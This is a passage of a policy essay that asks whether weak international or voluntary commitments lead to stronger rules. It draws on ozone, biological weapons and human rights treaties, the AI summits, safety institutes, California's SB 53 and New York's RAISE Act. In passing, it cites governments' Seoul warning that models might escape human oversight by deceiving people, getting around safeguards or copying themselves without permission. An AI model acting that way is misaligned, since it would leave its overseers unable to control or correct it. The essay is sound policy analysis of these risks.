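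A simplified version of Barrett's argument, with invented numbers, shows how serious the participation problem can be. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its emissions at a cost of 10, and each country's cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all of them cut, each receives 300 in benefits at a cost of 10. But a country that cuts alone loses 7, so none will start by itself.

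Four countries could form a treaty because each would gain 12 and pay 10. If one left, the other three would gain only 9 each from continuing, so they would stop too. All four therefore have a reason to stay. A fifth country would gain 15 and pay 10 if it joined, but it does better by staying out and gaining 12 for free. The treaty stays at four members even though everyone would be far better off with 100 members.

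Now suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.1. Joining still costs a country a net 7. Once there are more than 70 members, staying out costs more than joining, so everyone else wants to join. With fewer members, the restrictions aren't enough to make outsiders join, so a treaty like this needs a large initial group. The Montreal Protocol had one because it could take effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of CFC consumption had ratified it.

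Trade restrictions are harder to use against climate change than against ozone depletion because producing almost anything uses energy. DeSombre points out that ozone-destroying chemicals were a specific group of manufactured products with fairly limited uses. In 2026 the European Union began charging importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement, which is a small step toward Barrett's approach.

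Governments have also used the ozone treaty itself to limit warming. Some of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, called HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, members agreed to phase them down, with support from the existing fund. This could reduce warming in 2100 by about half a degree Celsius, according to C2ES's *The Montreal Protocol*. It is a good example of the stepping-stone effect, because governments could add a new problem to institutions that already worked, although the ozone treaty had been strong for decades by then.

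### The biological weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The ban is broad and legally binding, but the treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or one of its allies may have a veto.

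The convention required little of the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but a great deal of the Soviet Union, which signed and then secretly expanded its programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business, did part of the work, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

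The Soviet Union might have built these weapons even without the convention. But its signature gave other governments some false reassurance, and the lack of inspections made the deception much easier. The convention may still have discouraged other countries, and it gave Western governments a legal basis for pressing Moscow once defectors revealed the programme.

Members have repeatedly tried to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many haven't done so consistently. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and visits to facilities. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets and biodefence work. Members set up a new working group in 2022, but the convention still has no verification system.

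The convention did help by committing its members to keep negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. The resulting treaty, completed in 1993, has an international inspectorate. A chemical weapons ban is easier to verify because a military stockpile is large, whereas a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a reason to support ratification. The weak convention may therefore have made a strong chemical weapons treaty slightly more likely, although the negotiations took another two decades.

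### Do empty promises improve human rights?

Human rights treaties offer much more data, because many countries have signed several of them and few have faced serious penalties for violations. Researchers disagree about the treaties' effects.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) examined nearly 40 years of data from 166 countries on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Hathaway compared each country's record with the record expected from its wealth, population, level of democracy, involvement in war and performance the year before. In most versions of the analysis, ratifying a global treaty made no statistically significant difference. Where there was a significant difference, ratification was associated with a worse record than expected. For example, countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention had more recorded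 violations in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among fully democratic countries, however, Hathaway found some evidence that ratification was associated with better practices.

Hathaway explains the bad results by arguing that a government can easily ratify a treaty that nobody enforces, and that this gesture may "offset pressure for costly changes in policies". But Hathaway acknowledges that the results might also arise because abusive governments are more likely to ratify, or because outsiders find out more about violations in countries that have ratified.

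Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, found both displacement and a stepping-stone effect. They rated repression in 153 countries from 1976 to 1999 on a five-point scale, using reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. They also counted how many of six major treaties each country had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. Countries that had ratified more treaties were more repressive than expected, while those with more memberships in these organisations were less so. The increase in repression associated with one additional treaty was about as large as the decrease associated with 200 to 300 additional memberships.

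A government that ratifies a human rights treaty for show may then face less outside pressure and treat people worse, but activists can also hold it to its promise. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this "the paradox of empty promises". Holding a government to its promise can take a long time. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties in their study by 1992, but they report that abuses there were at their most extreme in 1994 and 1995.

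Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, finding that ratification led to better practices on average. Simmons expected treaties to help most where activists could use them. People in stable democracies can make demands but already have most of the rights in question, while people in stable dictatorships have every reason to want those rights but little chance of getting them. The gains should therefore be largest in countries between these extremes, especially those moving away from dictatorship. Simmons tested this with statistics on civil and political rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, along with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. The in-between countries did gain the most.

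A treaty can work inside a country by putting an issue on the government's agenda, giving people a basis for lawsuits, or encouraging them to organise. In Chile, Augusto Pinochet presumably thought it was harmless to ratify the UN convention against torture, but later governments used it to hold him accountable. Simmons also describes later work with Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg, which found that new national constitutions resembled the main treaty on civil and political rights more closely in countries that had ratified it.

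### Why the human rights studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging across different kinds of country. If treaties help in countries where activists have some room to work and do nothing in settled dictatorships, a single worldwide figure can hide the benefit. The three studies are fairly compatible on this point, since all found that treaties work better in some political settings or alongside outside groups. *Justice Lost*, a later article by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, looked at repressive states and concluded that human rights law fails to matter where people most need it.

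The measurements may also be wrong. *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that organisations monitoring abuse have gained better information and adopted stricter standards, so they might rate a country as badly in 1999 as in 1979 even if its conduct had improved. More countries were ratifying treaties over the same period, so treaties could appear to make repression worse when only the monitoring had changed. *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss 2017) corrects for this change and finds that ratification was associated with greater respect for human rights.

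A result in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's 2005 study fits this explanation. When they allowed for differences between years that affected all countries, the link between treaties and greater repression shrank by about half and was no longer statistically significant. The link with non-governmental organisations remained. They also removed each country's past record from that version of the analysis, so it isn't a clean test of Fariss's argument, but it makes the evidence that treaties increase repression look fragile.

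There is also some direct evidence against the idea that governments ratify treaties to relieve outside pressure. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) describes a study by Simmons and Richard Nielsen, who found virtually no sign that ratifying countries received more aid, trade or investment. They also searched 3,625 daily briefings by the US State Department and found that it completely ignored ratifications. Amnesty International didn't go easier on countries that had ratified either. If outsiders barely notice a promise, it probably doesn't relieve much pressure from them. AI pledges differ because companies announce them at the White House or at summits and receive a lot of attention.

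Simmons also tested whether learning about a treaty commitment changes people's views. Survey participants said whether a country should limit psychological abuse of detainees even if this made it harder to gather intelligence. Some were also told that their country had ratified a treaty banning such abuse. This raised the share answering yes from 56% to 67% in the United States and from 37% to 50% in Colombia. The participants were mainly academics and students, so the general public might react differently.

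This is almost the opposite of what happened in the experiments where learning about companies' voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation. The results may differ because people who heard about a ratified treaty learned what their government had an obligation to do, while people who heard about a voluntary programme learned that companies were already doing something. If so, a pledge is more likely to increase pressure for a law when people hear about it as an unmet obligation than as progress.

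### When have governments strengthened weak treaties?

The ozone, climate and biological weapons conventions all allowed for further agreements, and their members met regularly. The opportunity to add stronger rules therefore isn't enough to make a weak treaty strong. The table compares these three conventions and the oil tanker rules on conditions that seem to have mattered more.

| Treaty | Did governments make it much stronger? | Was it affordable to comply? | Did staying out cost much? | Was compliance easy to check? |
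|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, within eight years | Yes, as substitutes appeared | Yes, because of trade restrictions | Fairly, from production and trade data |
| Oil tankers | Yes, after 24 years | Yes, though the tanks were expensive | Yes, ports could detain ships | Yes, once the rule covered equipment |
| Climate | Partly | Increasingly, as clean energy became cheaper | Very little | Fairly, from data on fuel use |
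| Biological weapons | No | Yes, for countries that didn't want the weapons | Very little | No |

The climate treaties suggest that checking compliance isn't enough, since governments can estimate one another's fossil fuel emissions fairly well but have no agreed way to punish those that do too little. Most countries give up little by complying with the biological weapons ban, but they can't verify whether the few determined to cheat are complying. Putting countries that stay out of a treaty at a disadvantage looks especially important, because it helped with both participation and enforcement in the two treaties that became much stronger.

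Voting rules may also affect whether a treaty gets stronger. Ozone treaty members could tighten existing limits by majority vote, whereas the climate and biological weapons talks generally require consensus, so a few countries can block progress. But governments are probably more willing to accept majority voting when they don't expect to lose much from it. The favourable economics of protecting ozone may therefore explain both the voting rule and the deep cuts.

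Four treaties are too few to show how much each condition contributes, and the conditions tend to occur together. Where all of them are present, governments might have reached a strong treaty without a weak one first. DeSombre considers ozone an unusually easy case, partly because scientists resolved the main uncertainties quickly and the largest producers' interests came to match the treaty.

Human rights treaties have developed differently. Governments mostly left enforcement weak, but activists and courts in some countries gave the promises more force. This requires people who want what the treaty promises and can safely demand it. Judges who will rule against the government also help.

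Weak agreements also need time to develop. The ozone treaties grew much faster than the aviation standards that Wildeford compares with AI. Even so, countries took more than seven years after the Vienna Convention to agree on a 1996 deadline for ending CFCs, which was then three years away.

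## What have the AI summits led to?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, and the most useful results are government testing institutes and a regular scientific report. The declarations are less impressive, since governments described catastrophic risk most precisely at the second summit, barely mentioned it at the third and left it out at the fourth. Over the same period, the EU, California and New York passed laws requiring companies to write a safety framework, which companies had promised to do at one of the summits. This is the best evidence in AI policy that weak commitments can be a stepping stone to stronger ones, though the policies companies already had probably influenced the laws more than the summit did.

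### How the wording on catastrophic risk changed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed on the first summit declaration at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce these dangers, but did not require them to do anything. The participants promised one another little beyond research, national policies and another meeting.

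At Seoul in May 2024, governments wrote "severe" instead of "catastrophic" but were much more specific. In their statement, which the Australian government reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers warned that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups get chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit. China joined the discussions but is not on the list of signatories in the British government's closing announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

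About 60 countries signed the Paris statement of February 2025. They praised the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but wrote mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy use and economic opportunity. The statement contains no thresholds and no mention of catastrophic risk, so the governments apparently dropped the plan they had made in Seoul. By then, most of the companies had at least published the frameworks they had promised.

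The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". The closest it comes is recognising the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Companies separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages, neither of which has much to do with catastrophic risk.

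| Summit | Who agreed | Wording on severe risk | What governments planned next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, UK and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Shared research and another summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and UK but not China | "Severe" risks from weapons and from models that evade oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds |
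| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | A general aim that AI should be safe and trustworthy | Work on access, jobs and energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, including the US, UK and China | None | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |

After Seoul, the summit texts required less and more countries signed them. The United States refused the Paris text but accepted the New Delhi one, which did not require it to do anything. Climate negotiators face a similar trade-off between wide participation and strong commitments.

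The change of US president in January 2025 explains only part of the decline. In October 2024, a month before the US election, Csernatoni (2024) had already written in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that France was downplaying safety in favour of economic growth.

### Was Paris a step backwards?

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" in a Parmy Olson column in the Taipei Times. He wanted the summit to address the concerns in the International AI Safety Report, published the month before. He also thought governments should have made the voluntary commitments from the first two summits mandatory, requiring companies to test new systems before release and share the results.

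Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France, who co-chaired the summit's working group on governance, described a different aim. They wrote in their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups had met for seven months to find points of consensus on subjects from technical standards to safety frameworks. Australia said in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) that the summit statement it had signed built on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations.

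A group that large can usefully identify what everyone accepts, but its statements will tend to leave out whatever an important member dislikes. Even so, the Paris text failed to satisfy two of the most important members, the US and the UK. US Vice President JD Vance complained that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, while a British spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

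Tegmark's demand for mandatory testing therefore had no realistic chance of American support, and most frontier companies are American. But France could have kept the Seoul wording on weapons and loss of control, which it had signed nine months earlier. It could also have reported on the thresholds. Tegmark was right on those points, because the Paris summit was a retreat even by the standards of voluntary agreements.

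Csernatoni criticizes the summits more broadly as "pageantry" in which leaders produce symbolic declarations that obscure the need for enforceable rules. She doesn't want to abolish them, since she thinks voluntary commitments matter early on and summits could help bring about binding agreements.

No summit has led to a binding agreement, but it's doubtful that one was possible. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, argues that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI companies through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. Chatham House expects serious international rules to emerge only after a crisis, if at all. The summits' pageantry may have given people a false impression of progress, but it probably didn't prevent a treaty.

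### The safety institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the most substantial thing associated with the summits, although its funding came first. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, before it announced the Bletchley summit, and turned the taskforce into the institute that November. The government might have done so without the summit, but the summit gave ministers a deadline and a reason to have something to show.

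The institute reports it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026, the Treasury announced another £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). These are large sums for a government research body, but Chatham House points out that leading AI companies spend more than the original £100 million in a week.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and several other national institutes use its testing software. Its first public report on trends, based on two years of tests, found that companies' safeguards were improving, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Finding a vulnerability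 doesn't guarantee that the company fixes it, and outsiders can't easily check how often companies do. Still, a government with only a declaration could not have found these vulnerabilities.

In February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still studies whether models behave as intended and how people could control one that doesn't, so the renaming seems to have changed its work on catastrophic risk less than critics might have feared.

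The United States announced its own institute at Bletchley, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). Days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that included plans for testing powerful models, so the country would probably have created some testing body without the summit. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With a staff and a budget, it proved much harder to discard than a declaration. The proposed SAFE AI Act would give it new powers.

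The summits may have mattered more for other countries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten that have set up similar institutes, often with British help. At Seoul, governments promised to create or expand such institutes and to link them in a network, which they launched that November. In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety" from its name too.

The British institute's main weakness is that it has no legal power to demand models for testing, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the US government. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to let it test their models, but most were slow to comply. By 2026 the institute regularly had access to models before release, but in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

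### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report depended on the summits more directly. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley and asked Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, to lead it. Experts nominated by governments and international organisations advise on its contents. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report before Paris and the second before New Delhi.

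The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, which suggests that governments would eventually have wanted something similar. The summit probably brought the report forward by about two years. That is a long time in AI, and the earlier report gave governments a common account of risks that many of them had barely considered.

The report's effect on policy is harder to see. Each edition came out just before a summit, when it should have had the most influence, yet governments wrote less about severe risk in Paris than in Seoul, and nothing about it in New Delhi. Perhaps the report matters more to the officials who draft laws and test models than to the leaders who sign declarations.

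### How a company policy became a legal duty

At Seoul, companies promised to publish and follow safety frameworks. In the British government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Bengio welcomed them but added that governments would obviously have to take other regulatory measures. Ben Garfinkel, who directs GovAI, expected them to help the public judge whether companies were doing enough.

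Garfinkel was right, since the framework ratings described earlier would have been impossible without published frameworks. (METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) links to frameworks published by IBM and Samsung, two signers missing from those ratings.) Hendrycks's prediction also came true, at least in that laws on frameworks followed.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign the code but still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

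California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a company to write, publish and follow a framework if the company has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. The table compares these two laws and the EU's rules with the Seoul pledge. The EU entries describe what a company agrees to by signing the Code.

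| | Seoul pledge | EU Code and AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the public see the framework? | Yes, apart from sensitive details | Only a summary, and only where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes, apart from sensitive details | Yes, apart from sensitive details |
| Who sets the risk thresholds? | The company | The company, under the regulator's supervision | The company | The company |
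| Must the company stop if the risk is too high? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Must outsiders test the model? | No | Usually | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Companies promised more at the Seoul summit than California or New York now requires. Neither state forbids a company from releasing a model that the company considers too dangerous. But if a company promises in its framework not to release such a model, the state can punish it for breaking that promise.

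### What the laws added

The clearest addition is a penalty, but its maximum size varies widely. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1.5 billion in the EU.

The laws also require more than frameworks, and their requirements are more specific than anything companies promised at Seoul. California requires companies to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon be killed or seriously hurt. New York requires reports within 72 hours. California also protects employees who report serious dangers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

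Since August 2026, the European Commission, unlike Britain's institute, has been able to demand information and access to a model in order to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. Chatham House calls the Code "highly contested" and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure because it isn't binding. This is a fair worry about the Code's details, which go well beyond the Act's general duties. If the Commission softened those details under American pressure, companies could do much less and still comply with the law.

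No fine under any of these framework rules seems to be on public record as of early December 2026. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and New York's law hasn't taken effect.

An early dispute in California shows how difficult enforcement could be. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without protections against misalignment. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required these protections because the company had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. To settle the dispute, a regulator would have had to interpret a framework that OpenAI had written and could revise.

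### Did the laws also copy the weaknesses?

Companies still largely choose their own risk thresholds, especially in the United States, where the two state laws set no maximum level of risk. Governments never produced the shared thresholds they planned at the Seoul summit, so legislators had no agreed standard to use instead.

A legal duty to follow its own framework can give a company a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to pause at a specific threshold, while its rival promises only to consider appropriate measures. The first company would break the law if it failed to pause, but it would be hard to prove that the second had broken it, so a cautious lawyer would advise the first to adopt the vaguer wording.

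Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Two months later, it withdrew its general promise to pause. SB 53 was already in force but didn't prevent the withdrawal. Under the law, a company that materially changes its compliance framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission.

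Legislators in both states had tried to go further. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines and brought the law much closer to California's. It looks like California's weaker law displaced a stronger one in New York, because once California had turned company practice into law, opponents of the New York bill had a milder model to point to.

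The weaknesses may not be permanent. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the legislature every year, starting by January 2027, and the Commission can revise the Code. The federal bills of late 2026 would add government testing or approval of models, so weaker state laws haven't stopped legislators from asking for more.

### Did the laws need the Seoul pledge?

The dates suggest that lawmakers didn't need the Seoul commitments very much. In December 2023, EU negotiators had already agreed on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed at Seoul. In California, Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, which would have required written safety protocols, in February 2024.

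Companies began publishing safety policies even earlier. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, before the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs ahead of the Bletchley summit. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit. When METR first compared such policies, it could find only these three detailed examples.

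The pledge could still have helped in two ways. It spread frameworks to companies that had none, which made it harder to argue that writing one was impractical. It also gave the people drafting the EU Code, who began work a few months later, more examples to borrow from. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. This closely fits the pattern of codification, but the legislature was describing the companies' practice rather than the pledge, and could have written much the same thing about the three original frameworks.

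So the stepping-stone claim is well supported for voluntary company policies but weakly supported for the summit. The pledge probably made the laws a little easier to write and defend, but Europe and California would likely have passed such laws without it.

### Britain still has no law

Britain hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, but it hasn't made frontier developers' safety promises binding. At the time of the Seoul summit, Computer Weekly asked the responsible government department when it would push for mandatory commitments. It replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Mike Johnson gave a similar answer about the White House accord more than two years later.

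The Seoul pledge didn't end the push for binding rules in Britain. The Labour Party won the election that July after promising such rules for the companies building the most powerful models. Chatham House attributes the lack of progress since then to the government's wish to attract American investment and stay close to US policy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. Having a respected institute may have made the delay easier to accept, but there's no direct evidence that the institute caused it.

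On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, his office announced (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Governments could take this up at the next summit, in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027 (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Such a principle would bring back the concern about loss of control that disappeared after Seoul. To go further than the Seoul text, governments would also have to agree on what counts as losing control and who would check.

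## Should people who want strong rules support weak ones?

People who want strong rules should usually support weak ones, provided that they say publicly what the weak measure lacks and that it doesn't override anything stronger. The case for refusing is strongest when supporting a weak measure would take up months that campaigners could have spent on a strong one. The two sides often disagree more about what to say about a weak measure than about how to vote on it.

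The choice also depends on who is making it. A legislator has to vote yes or no on the bill at hand. Voting takes little time, so the legislator mainly has to consider what would happen if the bill failed. A campaigner has a small staff and competes for limited public attention, so working for a weak rule can leave less of both for a strong one. A lab employee may have to decide whether to help write a safety framework or defend it to outsiders. Employees can also see whether the company keeps its promises, and fewer people will be watching for broken ones if the worried employees all refuse to take part.

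### The case for accepting

One reason to start with voluntary commitments is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. Wildeford argues that companies can show a practice is workable before legislators impose it on everyone, and that badly designed rules do lasting damage. His example is the US environmental review law, which has delayed clean energy projects and under which a full review can take four or five years. He also thinks a published promise helps outsiders see where a company stands and push for more.

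But Wildeford expects this to work only if governments and the public keep paying attention, and he doubts that AI allows much learning from mistakes. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapsed there in 1911 and killed 78 people, but an AI failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to pass a law afterward.

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, law professor Salib (2025) argues more bluntly for accepting imperfect laws. He was answering critics of New York's RAISE Act who said they wanted rules on catastrophic risk but kept opposing actual bills in the hope of a better federal one. He thought they should reject a bill only if they could describe a better one and had reason to expect Congress to offer it. He called four years "an eternity in the world of AI". Eighteen months after he wrote, Congress still hasn't passed an AI safety law,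 while a weakened RAISE Act is about to take effect.

Salib also expected states to copy the first well-drafted law. Copying did happen, but New York's governor moved the state's bill towards California's weaker text, so copying can spread weak terms too.

Some weak measures are much more useful than others as a basis for stronger ones. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* advocates a global ban on superintelligence until someone can prove it safe, but still favours several modest rules. Protections for whistleblowers and duties to report incidents could reveal frightening behaviour that persuades governments to act. A standards body would settle who oversees the companies under a later law. The essay argues that making companies announce large training runs is of little use unless the government can also restrict those runs.

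*What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?* makes a similar case for the two state laws. The laws established frontier models as something to regulate and catastrophic risk as the reason, so legislators can add stricter requirements if good outside auditing develops. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, calls the general idea "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He means that society should be able to slow AI down if the evidence shows it has to. A pledge that produces no staff, information or legal definitions does nothing to build that ability.

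### The case for holding out

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Gabriel Alfour, who devised its plan for lobbying politicians directly, thinks most voters and politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that policy groups worry too much about respectability to tell them. He complains that indirect approaches have diverted money, talent and attention from honest ones.

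Alfour reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. A commenter on the essay doubted that politicians' signatures showed the approach was working. This seems fair, since a politician risks little by signing and the signature binds nobody, which makes it a weak commitment too. Neither the campaign nor the country's summit and testing institute has yet given Britain a frontier AI law.

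Nate Soares worries more about credibility. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he asks why people who thought everyone was going to die would propose a bill asking for annual reports. He thinks listeners find the mismatch "fishy". He had advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for enforceable rules. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Politicians had talked about AI regulation as a burden on a normal industry, and Soares concluded that they had never understood what the bill was for.

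Soares admits that the veto of SB 1047 fitted both views. It's hard to see which opponents a stronger bill would have won over, since the companies and investors who lobbied against SB 1047 would have disliked it even more. His better evidence is the response to his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for endorsements, five gave strong praise. That suggests serious people will listen to a blunt warning, though it doesn't show that they would vote for a ban. When Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would do so publicly.

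Endorsing a weak measure can also lend it credibility. If a group known for warning about extinction welcomes a pledge, a politician can cite the group as proof that the problem is under control. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* takes this "regulation fatigue" seriously but finds the evidence inconclusive. Its most rigorous source is a 1983 review of experiments on whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect.

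The same author thought that endorsing SB 53 or the RAISE Act had almost no downside, because neither was competing with a stronger bill. What happened in New York is a reason to doubt this, because SB 53 became an alternative to the stronger version of the RAISE Act.

### Is there enough time to build up slowly?

Suppose a strong law takes three steps: companies make a pledge, a modest law makes it binding, and a later law adds real limits. If each step has a 60% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The total time needed is the sum of the times for each step.

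California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*), about 16 months after the Seoul pledge. Three steps at that pace would take four years, so a path that started in December 2026 would end in December 2030. The ozone treaties took nearly eight years to go from no limits to an early deadline for phasing out the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

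The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows its development. If they're right, even one 16-month step starting now would finish too late, in April 2028. They could easily be wrong by several years, but a plan that depends on that is risky.

Companies have already published frameworks, though, and states now require them by law. If only the last step remains, the chance of success in the example rises from 22% to 60%. That is a good reason to build on existing laws, but it makes another pledge less attractive unless the pledge covers something new, as the White House accord did with outside audits.

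Steps can also come much faster after a frightening event. Governments already had a framework for ozone talks when scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and they agreed on binding limits a little over two years later. An AI disaster might produce a law within weeks, and legislators in a hurry would probably use whatever definitions and institutions they already had.

Short timelines can even be an argument for voluntary action, because companies can start immediately. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, wrote in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that companies cut corners without enforcement. Yet he joined Wiener in asking the companies to agree on a shared pace. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* that AI was likely to move faster than "the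 current speed of government action".

Holding out is also unlikely to succeed. The table uses invented numbers to compare the three steps with trying to win one strong law directly.

| | Three steps | One strong law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, given enough time | 22% | 10% |
| Time needed | 4 years | 2 years |
| Chance that dangerous AI takes longer than that | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a strong law in time | About 4% | 4% |

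In this example, the slow path would be about twice as likely to succeed as the direct attempt if there were sure to be enough time. Short timelines make the two equally likely to succeed, and even shorter ones would favour the direct attempt.

When the odds are this close, what each path leaves behind if it fails matters more. The slow path has a 60% chance of producing at least a pledge, while the direct attempt has a 90% chance of producing nothing. The pledge's value depends on its direct effect (d in the earlier net-effect formula) and on whether it falsely reassures people.

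Nobody has a good estimate of the 10%. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* expresses doubt that protests against future superintelligence can attract large crowds yet, especially with hedged demands such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does. New campaigns are trying to change this. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

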